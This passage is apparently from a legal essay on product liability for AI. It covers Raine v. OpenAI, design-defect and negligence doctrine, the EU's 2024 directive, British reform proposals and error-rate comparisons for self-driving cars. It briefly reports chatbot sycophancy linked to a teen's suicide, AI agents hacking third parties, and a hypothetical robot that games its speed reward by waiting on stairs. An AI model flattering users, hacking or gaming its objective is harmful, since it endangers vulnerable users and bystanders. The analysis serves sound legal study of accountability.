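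The order's distinction is hard to apply to trained behaviour. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) counts defaults, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards as design. A tendency to agree with whatever a user writes comes from training, which is a design process, but it reaches the user as words. One way to separate complaints about design from complaints about ideas is to look at the alternative the claimant proposes. A claimant who wants the app to stop a role-play once a child mentions suicide is complaining about how the app operates, while one who wants it never to express a certain opinion about death is much closer to complaining about ideas.

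### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

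The complaint also proposes an alternative design. The parents allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). This evidence is promising because a company can hardly argue that a feature it already uses is infeasible. The court would still have to consider how the block might affect other users. Some people in distress could lose a conversation that would have directed them to help, and the block would also cut off some novelists and nurses who ask about self-harm for their work.

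OpenAI attributes the death partly to "misuse", because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. In engineers' terms, the lawyer was arguing that the model was working as trained and that this was the defect. The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in late April does not directly prove his point, because OpenAI released it two weeks after the boy's death, so the parents need evidence about the earlier versions the boy used.

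In February 2026 a California judge ordered that the *Raine* case be coordinated with similar suits (Murphy, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge now in charge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in these cases, and in October it told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026).

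A ruling for OpenAI would not end the litigation, because the parents are also suing for negligence. Eight state attorneys general relied on consumer laws instead when they sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October over ChatGPT's design and safety claims (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

### Design defect, negligence or strict liability

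Scholars disagree about whether these doctrines are enough. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks that existing legal principles can trace harm to human choices. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists his five layers: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards. The first three are design choices in the Restatement's sense, so his account supports the view that design defect law can handle trained behaviour. But a claimant who traces a harm to the objective must also show that a different objective would have done better, and hardly anyone outside a few companies can afford to retrain a large model to find out. The company's internal experiments could provide that evidence if it ran the right ones and a court orders it to disclose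 them.

Negligence depends instead on the developer's conduct, such as whether it tested for a known danger and acted on warnings. That fits a case like the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released without a test for flattery and despite its testers' unease. A claimant could use emails and test records to prove carelessness, but would still have to show that more care would have prevented the injury. Courts have little to measure an AI developer's care against, because there is no settled professional standard. Sharma (2025) would create one in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* by licensing AI engineers and having them write technical and ethical standards for each field.

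Even with better standards, negligence law leaves a stranger with the loss when a careful developer's AI agent damages the stranger's computers. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, would shift that risk from the public to the companies that seek to profit from AI. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also wants to change the law to hold companies responsible for what their systems do. Ordinary product liability is often called strict, but it still requires a defect. Under a fully strict rule, the developer pays for any harm its system causes, and nobody has to compare designs.

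Under such a rule, the maker pays for the harm a system causes but gets no credit for the harm it prevents. Suppose the motorway assistant causes 40 serious crashes a year and prevents 300. Its maker would pay $20 million for the 40 and receive nothing for the 300. If the assistant earns less than that, the maker may withdraw it, and there will be 260 more serious crashes a year. Supporters can answer that buyers will pay more for a safer car and that the price can include the damages. This works only if buyers notice the difference in safety, and it works less well for a free chatbot.

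When a model works as trained, design defect and negligence are similar claims. Both require the jury to ask what a sensible developer would have done, and the Nevada court described the Restatement's test as negligence with an extra burden. The practical question is who must compare the released model with a possible alternative. California's rule, which gives the developer that burden, seems the best existing answer because the developer can run the comparison and the injured person usually can't.

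### The American Law Institute's project and the bills in Congress

The American Law Institute is working on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, with Geistfeld as reporter. It chose principles instead of a restatement because there are still few AI cases to restate. According to Ballard Spahr, the project covers whether AI systems are products or services, how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users, and what reasonable care requires in testing, monitoring and guardrails. The project was still in draft in May 2026, and courts would be free to ignore the final version.

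Members of Congress have proposed settling some of these questions by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Senator Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 addresses the design test in more detail and would excuse claimants from proving a reasonable alternative design if the design at issue is "manifestly unreasonable" (Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*). The Restatement's comments allow a similar exception, but their example is an exploding cigar, so courts might apply the exception to very few AI systems.

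Two proposals from October 2026 address harm to third parties. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if they knew, or had reason to know, of the agents' hacking abilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Under this negligence standard, a claimant would not have to argue about whether the agent malfunctioned.

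Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the bill passed, courts would have to decide whether "state AI laws" include the ordinary product liability rules under which the Raines and the Benavides family sued.

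## The defect test in the new European product liability law

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product, and an injured person does not have to propose a better design. American courts are still divided on both points. The directive replaces one from 1985. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products that a company places on the EU market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products.

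European Union member states must turn a directive into national law. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which lawmakers finalised that September, begins with 64 recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the articles. Its plainest statements about AI are in these recitals, which judges can use to interpret the articles but which can't create a rule that the articles lack.

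### What the law covers

The manufacturer of a defective product has to compensate the people the product harms, however careful the manufacturer was. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free software is covered too if the company supplies it in the course of business. A chatbot maker could therefore hardly repeat OpenAI's argument that it offers a "software based service". It might argue instead that a harmful answer is information, which recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product, as it does the contents of an e-book.

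Only individuals can claim under this law, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. Discrimination alone does not count as damage, so a patient who missed out on the programme because of the cost-trained risk score would have to show that this harmed their health.

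### The safety the public may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Recital 30 explains that the expected safety is what the public at large may expect, so neither an injured driver's hopes nor the engineers' knowledge determines whether a product is defective. The test concerns safety, not fitness for use, so a robot vacuum cleaner isn't defective in this sense just because it leaves dust behind.

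A manufacturer gains little by showing that its model was working as trained. The directive has no separate categories for manufacturing and design defects, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the missing caravan pictures departed from the maker's plan. But the word "entitled" leaves the judge a lot to decide. Many drivers may expect an emergency brake that never misses anything, but a court is unlikely to hold that they are entitled to one. Judges have faced the same difficulty with medical implants that fail at a known rate.

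The court has to consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists nine of them. Under one, if a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. Lawmakers gave the example of a smoke alarm, but an automatic emergency brake has the same kind of purpose, so this circumstance could matter a great deal in the caravan crash. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, it accepted that Tesla's brake was never meant for crossing lorries. A manufacturer could still make that argument in Europe, but the court would also have to consider the failure of a brake sold to prevent collisions.

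Another circumstance is reasonably foreseeable use. According to recital 31, this includes misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the behaviour of a machine operator who loses concentration, or of a child. It probably covers a driver who looks at a phone because the car seems to be steering well, but is less likely to cover one who climbs into the back seat.

Warnings protect a manufacturer less than they would under a pure consumer-expectations test. Under Recital 31, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, so a maker can't avoid liability by listing every object its automatic brake might miss. But courts must also consider labels and instructions when deciding whether a product is defective. A system that its maker consistently presents as needing constant supervision may create lower expectations than one called "Autopilot". The courts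 will have to distinguish fair descriptions of a product from attempts to excuse a defect.

Recital 30 also allows a court to find a product defective without examining it if another product from the same series has already proved defective. The reason given is the high safety expectations for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. This approach suits a fleet of cars with identical model weights even better than a batch of implants, because the copies of the model don't vary, but it works badly for machines that each learn something different after sale.

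### Two readings of recital 32

Article 7 also requires the court to consider how the ability to keep learning after sale affects a product. Recital 32 bases this requirement on the public's legitimate expectation that software and algorithms will "prevent hazardous product behaviour". Under the recital, a company that gives its product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore "remain liable" for any harm that results.

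On a narrow reading, this sentence covers only products that change after sale. It begins with "Consequently" and follows a sentence about learning after a product reaches the market. "Develop" suggests that the behaviour did not exist at first, and "remain liable" sounds like an answer to a maker who says its responsibility ended with the sale. This reading would exclude a classifier with frozen weights, because it does not develop new behaviour and would have missed the caravan on the day the car left the factory.

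On a broad reading, the sentence covers any learned model. The public expects algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour whether or not they keep learning, and a driver has no reason to care when the weights last changed. Nobody at the company chose how the classifier would respond to an overturned caravan. By training a model instead of writing rules, the company accepted that the model might behave in ways its engineers had not expected, and that behaviour appears only when the model receives new inputs.

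The narrow reading fits the words better, but it doesn't clearly separate products that learn from products that don't. Some AI agents have frozen weights but keep notes about earlier tasks in a file. Such an agent may do something dangerous in its third month because of a note it wrote in its second, although its weights haven't changed. As far as its owner is concerned, its behaviour has developed after sale, so even the narrow reading should cover it.

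The choice between the readings also matters less than it may seem. The manufacturer of a frozen model is still liable if the product lacks the safety the public may expect. Neither reading makes a manufacturer liable for every unexpected harm, because Article 10 requires the claimant to prove a defect. Recital 32 is most useful against a manufacturer who argues that nobody could have predicted what its product would learn.

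Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, points to a more basic problem in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). She argues that AI products show "behavior", whereas traditional products have static conditions, and that the law has standards of behaviour for people and companies but not for products. Recital 32 does not supply a standard for products, so a judge deciding how a household robot ought to behave near a staircase has to fall back on what the public may expect.

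### Control, recalls and updates

Courts have traditionally judged a product by what the public could expect of it when it went on sale. Under the new directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the court also considers when that control ended. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply software updates. A car sold in 2027 might still receive them in 2035, so the court may have to consider what the public could expect of it in 2035.

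A manufacturer will often recall or retrain its product after a crash. The court must take a recall into account, but under recital 34 a recall does not by itself create a presumption that the product was defective. For example, Waymo's school-bus recall would help an injured child's claim under this law but would not decide it. Under recital 35, an update does not by itself prove that the old version was defective either. Without this rule, manufacturers might hesitate to release improvements. A claimant can still use the new version as evidence, for instance to show that the danger could have been avoided at little cost.

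An update can even turn an old product into a new one in law. The European Union directive calls this a substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

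Recital 40 applies this to "the continuous learning of an AI system" and treats the changed product as supplied on the day of the change. The date matters because claims generally expire ten years after a product goes on the market. Suppose a robot goes on sale in January 2027, its learning changes it substantially in March 2033, and it injures somebody in 2038. The right to claim expired in January 2037 if the ten years run from the sale, but lasts until March 2043 if they run from the change.

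But learning is usually gradual. A robot that adjusts its weights slightly every night may become dangerous over a year, although no single night's change was substantial. And a maker that wrote in its risk assessment that the robot might learn almost anything could claim to have foreseen the change. A sensible judge would reject such a vague forecast, though the definition gives the maker some basis for the claim.

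### What the claimant has to prove

A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence, Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of what is necessary and proportionate. A manufacturer can't refuse just because the evidence is a trade secret, since the court can restrict who sees it.

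Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the manufacturer must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A car maker might therefore have to tabulate its classifier's test scores by weather and type of vehicle. It is less clear that a court could order the company to retrain the model ten times with more pictures of overturned vehicles, since that would produce new evidence. The claimant may still be unable to obtain the experiment that would best show whether different training would have prevented the crash.

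Article 10 also requires the court to presume a defect, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption, in four situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm. Recital 46 includes products that lack the logging equipment the law requires.
- An "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.
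- Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in foreseeable use as an obvious malfunction. Demanding proof of a defect would be pointless there because nobody disputes it. The directive does not define "malfunction". If the standard is what ordinary people expect, a self-driving car that swerves into a barrier on an empty motorway malfunctions as plainly as the bottle. But the presumption has much the same limit as the American malfunction doctrine. If a car brakes late for a cyclist, its maker will dispute that anything malfunctioned, and a judge can hardly call a malfunction obvious when it is seriously disputed.

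The presumption for complex cases is more promising. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why this makes proof difficult. How much the presumption helps will depend on each country's standard of proof. Suppose the evidence persuades a judge that there is a 60 per cent chance the classifier relied on shadows and was unsafe for that reason. Where courts require a high degree of probability, the claimant would lose without the presumption but could win with it. In Ireland, where a civil claimant needs only a probability above 50 per cent, the presumption may change little.

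The presumption of defectiveness also helps claimants more with facts than with standards. It can spare a claimant from proving why a robot turned left. But when a system worked as trained, the hardest question is often how many errors the public has to accept, and machine learning isn't the reason that question is hard. An expert can explain in a minute that an automatic brake misses one obstacle in 50, but the judge still has to decide whether that is safe enough.

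The law also helps the claimant prove causation. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In a complex case, the court can also presume causation if the claimant shows that it is likely.

### The manufacturer's defences

Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The manufacturer loses this defence, which would otherwise be strong for a product that learns, if the defect comes from software within its control, the lack of a necessary safety update or a substantial modification. Recital 50 expressly includes machine-learning algorithms in the software exception. A manufacturer is also exempt if the defect resulted from obeying the law, but this will rarely help AI developers because no law specifies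 a model's weights.

The defence most likely to matter is the development risk defence, which covers undiscoverable defects. The manufacturer has to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Under recital 52, the court judges this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the manufacturer knew.

As with foreseeability, the result will depend heavily on how broadly the court describes the defect. The error on one picture may have been undiscoverable, but a car maker could hardly argue in 2027 that its system's reliance on shadows was. Geirhos, DeGrave and others had described learned shortcuts and ways of detecting them by 2020. The relevant period also includes the time the manufacturer keeps control of the product. If someone invents a test for a hidden flaw in 2029, a maker that can still update its 2027 cars may lose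 the defence for later crashes.

### A robot that waits on the stairs

Suppose a household robot goes on sale in February 2027. It carries laundry, fetches things, and learns from its owner, who praises it for coming quickly. After a few weeks it starts waiting at the top of the stairs, because it can reach every room fastest from there. One evening a guest trips over it and breaks her hip.

The guest can claim even though she didn't buy the robot. She can argue that the public is entitled to expect a household robot not to learn to block a staircase, and that any maker should expect owners to praise speed. Recital 32 supports her on either reading. Engineers could put a new copy of the robot in the same house. If it never waits on the stairs, the robot in the accident probably learned the habit there. That result would normally help the manufacturer by suggesting that the defect arose after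 the sale, but it doesn't here, because the manufacturer supplied the learning software and so controls it.

Under Article 13, the manufacturer could not reduce its liability to the guest by blaming the owner for rewarding the wrong thing, because the owner is a third party. If the owner had fallen instead, a court could reduce the compensation if the owner had been negligent, but praising a robot for being quick doesn't seem negligent. The defence that the defect was undiscoverable also looks weak, because specification gaming was well known long before 2027. The guest's biggest problem is likely to be preserving the evidence, because only one robot has the weights that produce the habit, and another night's learning may overwrite them.

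Now suppose the manufacturer had frozen the weights before the sale. It trained the model in simulated homes with an objective that rewarded fast responses and ignored people on the stairs, so every copy occasionally waits there. Recital 32 may not apply, but the guest hardly needs it, because the defect existed from the start and her lawyer can buy another robot and test it. If she wins, the next claimant can point out that his robot belongs to the same series.

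The parties would then argue mainly about frequency. Suppose 50,000 robots each stop 20 times a day, and one stop in 10,000 is at the stairs. An owner would see this about once every 500 days, but across the fleet it would happen 100 times a day. The manufacturer will say that no learned system is perfect. The guest can answer that a rule against stopping within a metre of a staircase would have cost very little. The directive does not require her to propose an alternative design, but this rule would probably be her best evidence.

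### Differences between countries

EU member states and Northern Ireland have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their laws, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026). Under Article 3, member states may not give consumers more or less protection than the directive does, but the article allows exceptions, and the outcome of the guest's claim could depend on some of them.

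The most important defence concerns undiscoverable defects. A member state may withdraw it for specific types of products if it considers this necessary, proportionate and justified by a public interest such as health or security. The state must notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. States that had exceptions under the 1985 directive may keep them. A manufacturer could therefore have this defence in one country but not in another, even for the same robot with the same weights.

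National law also determines the ordinary standard of proof, how compensation is calculated, and whether the guest can recover anything for pain and suffering. Member states will have to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database, which should help judges interpret recital 32 consistently.

### The Law Commission's proposals for Great Britain

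The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where claims rest on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025. One concern in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) was that courts assess a defect as of the time of supply, so people may have no claim for latent defects in new technologies. The consultation on its provisional proposals runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Commission's *Product liability* page gives late 2027 as the likely date of the final report, which the government need not follow.

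The Law Commission's proposals would make AI systems products, and Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) notes that the Law Commission also asks whether to include AI models. Recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll and autoplay would also count as products, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), so a British claimant in K.G.M.'s position would not have to rely on negligence.

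The commission would keep the question of what safety people are generally entitled to expect, but add seven principles. As Mondaq sets them out, a product would fail the test if any one of these were true:

1. Used as one could reasonably expect, it caused damage beyond what is ordinarily part of such use.
2. It carried a risk, and people had too little information to decide whether to accept it.
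3. It carried an avoidable risk without adequate instructions or warnings on how to avoid it.
4. A warning was inaccurate or unclear, or played down the risk.
5. At the time of supply, it was reasonably possible to remove or materially reduce the risk without compromising the product's benefits.
6. The benefits did not justify the risk, unless the risk was so well known that society accepts it.
7. At the time of supply, it was materially riskier than other available products with comparable or greater benefits.

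The fifth principle resembles the American test of a reasonable alternative design, and the seventh resembles NHTSA's comparisons between car makers, but a claimant could choose whichever principle suits the case. The driver who hit the caravan could rely on the first principle without proposing another design, because crashing into a large object is not an ordinary part of using an emergency brake. The fifth and seventh principles refer to the time of supply, so they fit the frozen robot better than the one that learned its habit at home.

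Lawyers disagree about how far this departs from EU law. Legal 500 predicts the same overall effect, because EU product safety rules contain similar principles. Mondaq describes the difference as important and predicts that claimants will find it easier to prove a defect. Mondaq's view seems more convincing, because a European judge weighs the circumstances in Article 7 together, whereas any one of the seven principles would be enough to establish a defect.

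The commission also proposes a new rule for claims that are exceptionally hard to prove. The manufacturer would have to either accept the alleged defect and pay reduced damages, or contest it and rebut a presumption in the claimant's favour. Legal 500 gives the reduced amount as 50 per cent, while Mondaq describes this as an adjustable starting point.

Suppose full damages are £100,000, nobody disputes causation, and contesting the claim would cost the manufacturer £20,000 that it cannot recover. If the manufacturer thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of losing, contesting would cost it £60,000 on average, so accepting the defect for £50,000 is cheaper. But a manufacturer that is almost certain to lose would also accept, and a claimant with an excellent case would receive only half of the damages. Courts could correct this if they were free to raise that share.

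## When an expected error counts as a defect

European and British courts ask what safety people are entitled to expect, but that test doesn't tell a judge how many errors people have to accept. The maker of a learned system usually knows before release roughly how often it will err, though not when. Suppose an automated driving system makes a dangerous mistake at one junction in 10,000, half as often as human drivers. The maker publishes both rates and sells cars that use the system, and one makes such a mistake and hits a cyclist. Engineers could have forecast roughly how many such accidents there would be, so it is unclear whether this one reveals a defect.

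Half of the system's mistakes happen at the 2 per cent of junctions where a cyclist is crossing. The table gives the expected mistakes at a million junctions, assuming that people err equally often at all of them.

| Junctions | Number | Mistakes by the system | Mistakes by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a cyclist | 20,000 | 50 (1 in 400) | 4 (1 in 5,000) |
| Without a cyclist | 980,000 | 50 (1 in 19,600) | 196 (1 in 5,000) |
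| All | 1,000,000 | 100 (1 in 10,000) | 200 (1 in 5,000) |

Overall, the system is twice as safe as people. Where there is a cyclist, it makes 12.5 times as many mistakes as they do.

### Three ways of judging the same mistakes

If every harmful error proves a defect, "defective" means no more than "harmful", and only a perfect product could be free of defects. The injured cyclist will still want the court to judge the single output, as people usually do when they talk about failures. The car hit him although he was in plain view, and its success at 9,999 other junctions did not protect him.

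The maker will ask the court to judge the overall rate. Replacing people with the system prevents 100 mistakes per million junctions, and lowering a threshold to remove this mistake might cause two others. On this view, whether a rate of one in 10,000 is acceptable doesn't depend on what happened to this cyclist, but an average doesn't show who gets hurt.

A court could instead judge the rate in a relevant subgroup, such as junctions with cyclists. Someone who meets 1,000 of these cars a year would face 2.5 mistakes a year instead of 0.2 if always on a bicycle, but 0.1 instead of 0.2 in the ordinary mixture of situations. If the difficult 2 per cent were junctions at dusk, most people would pass through them about equally often and would be safer on balance. The subgroup rate therefore matters most when the same people are in the subgroup every time.

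The figure of 12.5 is correct only if human mistakes are spread evenly across road users. They may not be, since human drivers also overlook cyclists. If 50 of the 200 human mistakes involved cyclists, the system would be exactly as safe as people at those junctions, and if 100 did, it would be twice as safe. The claimant needs accident figures for the subgroup under human drivers as well as under the system.

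A claimant could also choose the subgroup after the accident. If an expert compares 100 subgroups in which the system and people are equally safe, about five will still show a difference by chance at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. A court could guard against this by accepting only subgroups that engineers had reason to test before release, and cyclists would easily qualify. A maker that had tested the system with cyclists could also have acted on the result. If the car reliably handed over to an attentive person whenever a cyclist was crossing, the total number of mistakes would fall from 100 to 54, although the Autopilot crashes are a reason to doubt that handovers would be so reliable.

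The American vehicle regulator can partly avoid the choice, because under *Wheels* a "non-de minimis" number of failures may be enough to establish a defect even if the rate is low. Courts applying the European test have had to deal with known failure rates more directly.

### Infected blood, faulty pacemakers and worn hips

In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (High Court of Justice, 2001), 114 people claimed compensation for hepatitis C caught from transfusions or blood products. Doctors knew of the risk but rarely told patients about it, and the blood service did not begin routine screening until September 1991. About one bag in 100 carried the virus.

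Mr Justice Burton treated the infected bag as different from what the producer meant to supply, because ninety-nine bags in 100 would do no harm in normal use. He compared it with one tyre in a million that is weak because of an occasional flaw in the rubber. He rejected the argument that every bag was equally defective, or equally sound, because all of them carried the risk, calling it "a very philosophical approach". Patients had not accepted the risk and were not entitled to expect "a form of Russian roulette".

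Burton also held that a court should ignore whether the producer could have avoided the harm and what precautions would have cost. Otherwise, he reasoned, the case would become an inquiry into fault, which the 1985 European directive was supposed to make unnecessary. The law report, *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (High Court of Justice, 2001), adds that a producer who knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product does not escape responsibility merely because it can't tell which items are affected. Makers of learned systems are in a similar position, since they know the error rate but not which input will cause the next error.

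In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU Court of Justice considered series of pacemakers and implantable defibrillators in which some devices were faulty, but nobody could tell which ones while they were inside patients. The pacemakers were 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as normal, according to the High Court of Justice's *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018). The EU court rejected the maker's argument that each patient had to prove that his or her own device was faulty. In a passage quoted in *Don't skip a beat*, it said that the lack of safety lay in the devices' "abnormal potential for damage" and allowed courts to classify the whole series as defective. The maker must also pay to replace a device where this is necessary to restore the expected level of safety, according to the court's Czech press release, *Vykazuje-li lékařský přístroj potenciální vadu, všechny výrobky téhož modelu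 mohou být kvalifikovány* (2015).

In *Gee*, 312 people sued the maker of an artificial hip whose metal ball moved in a metal socket. All artificial hips shed tiny particles as they wear, and some patients' immune systems react badly to metal ones. Mrs Justice Andrews held that "the natural propensity of a hip implant to fail" can't be a defect, since all such implants would then be defective. A defect has to raise the risk above the level the public is entitled to expect. The claimants therefore had to compare the hip with others on the market, and they did not prove that it was materially more likely to fail within ten years.

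Andrews agreed that avoidability would have been irrelevant for infected blood, but she refused to treat it as irrelevant in every case. A new cancer drug may have a rare but serious side effect and still work better than all the others, and she thought a court could hardly judge its safety without considering that benefit. She also cited a case about hot drinks from McDonald's. A removable lid makes scalding more likely, but customers want to be able to take it off to drink.

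One of Andrews's examples bears on subgroups, though she did not discuss them as such. A drug causes strokes in 1 per cent of patients, but in 80 per cent of those who also take a second drug. She accepted that the defect would then be the combination, which raises the risk, and not the drug's ordinary tendency to cause strokes. A claimant could similarly argue that the driving system's defect is its error rate of one in 400 near cyclists, even if one in 10,000 is an acceptable background rate.

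### Which features carry over to models

A bag of blood is infected or clean before anyone uses it, but a classifier's error arises only when it processes a particular image. Burton compared the harmful item with others from the same producer. Every self-driving car in a fleet would make the same mistake at the same junction, so he would have treated the car as a standard product, which is harder to find defective than one that differs from the rest.

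A claimant might answer that each output, rather than each car, corresponds to a bag of blood. This comparison works best for a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, because it may answer the same question falsely once in 100 attempts, and the user can't tell which answer is false. But the blood service supplied bags, whereas the company supplies access to a model, and a court may regard a single answer as information rather than a product.

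Burton's emphasis on public knowledge in the blood case does carry over. A maker that publishes only the figure of one in 10,000 has not told cyclists about the one in 400. Even full publicity might not be enough, since Burton doubted that a warning could always make such a risk acceptable.

The pacemaker ruling and the new directive's recital on products from the same series both suit a fleet with identical weights. Investigators can test a fresh copy without surgery, and the maker can usually replace the software remotely, so a high error rate is both easier to prove and cheaper to correct. However, the pacemakers failed at 17 to 20 times the rate of normal devices, while the figure of 12.5 comes from comparing a machine with people. If every rival system has as much difficulty with cyclists, the maker can argue that its own system's potential for damage is not abnormal.

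The hip ruling gives makers of learned systems their best argument, because a classifier will err occasionally just as a joint will wear. But nobody can build a metal joint that sheds no metal, whereas engineers choose the classifier's threshold, training data and operational design domain, so it is difficult to call any particular error rate natural. The evidence also differs, because experts in *Gee* could draw on registers that followed thousands of hips for a decade, while a version of driving software may be on the road for only a few weeks before the maker replaces it.

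### What to compare the error rate with

The same error rate can pass one comparison and fail another. Suppose a system errs at one junction in 10,000. Its previous version erred at one in 8,000, the best rival system errs at one in 20,000, and the maker advertised one in 50,000. The system is better than people and its predecessor, but worse than its best rival and the advertised rate.

Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) uses the term "positive risk balance" for a system that is safer than a human driver. The paper recommends comparing the two under like conditions instead of using a national average. It also mentions stricter standards, such as comparing the system only with unimpaired drivers or aiming for no crashes that are the system's fault.

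Comparable driving conditions are hard to find. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen point out that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A system with half the average driver's death rate per mile could therefore owe its whole advantage to driving on safer roads.

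They also warn of a "risk subsidy". In an invented example, old cars crash ten times per million miles, while new cars with automatic emergency braking crash six times when a person drives and eight times with the automated driver switched on. The maker can truthfully say that its automated cars crash less than the average car, even though switching on the automation makes them more dangerous.

Deaths are too rare to settle the comparison quickly. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a maker would need them to drive about 220 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet was driving in late 2025, this would take more than two years. Injuries and minor crashes provide evidence sooner, but it isn't clear how well they predict deaths.

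The public may want a much larger safety margin than makers do. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, in which people would tolerate a system four to five times as safe as human drivers but wanted roughly a hundredfold improvement before broadly accepting it. Under the European test, such answers don't bind a judge.

Comparing a system with its best rival shows what was technically possible, as *Gee* illustrates, but a system is not necessarily defective because a rival is better. The developer's own claim is a fair standard for buyers who relied on it, but if it were the only standard, developers could protect themselves by claiming very little. Comparing a model with its previous version is useful mainly for finding new failures, since an improvement on a bad version can still be unsafe.

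### Geistfeld's fleet and the careful driver

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, has made the best-known case for judging the overall error rate. The problem he addresses, according to NYU Law's *Mark Geistfeld driverless cars tort liability*, is that some driverless cars will crash because their operating system malfunctions, and others will crash even though it "functions as designed".

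Geistfeld argues that a fleet running one operating system has, in effect, a single driver. The maker designed one way of driving for every junction, so a court should judge the design by how the whole fleet performs. If testing before sale shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, he would regard the design as reasonably safe, whatever the circumstances of a particular crash. The maker would also have to warn buyers of the remaining risk, which it could do by telling them the cost of insuring the car.

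The rule would give makers a clear target and let courts decide many cases without examining millions of weights. But Geistfeld would keep strict liability for broken hardware and programming errors, and a maker would still be liable for negligence if it designed the system to treat bystanders worse than its customers. The system in the table just meets the twofold threshold. It is unclear whether its record with cyclists would count as such unequal treatment, because nobody chose to favour the passengers if the cause was a shortage of training pictures.

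Proving the twofold advantage before sale would also be difficult. The distance the fleet would have to drive without a fatality would double to about 440 million miles. A maker would have to rely on simulation, minor crashes and test drives instead, so a finding that the fleet was safe enough would rest partly on a forecast.

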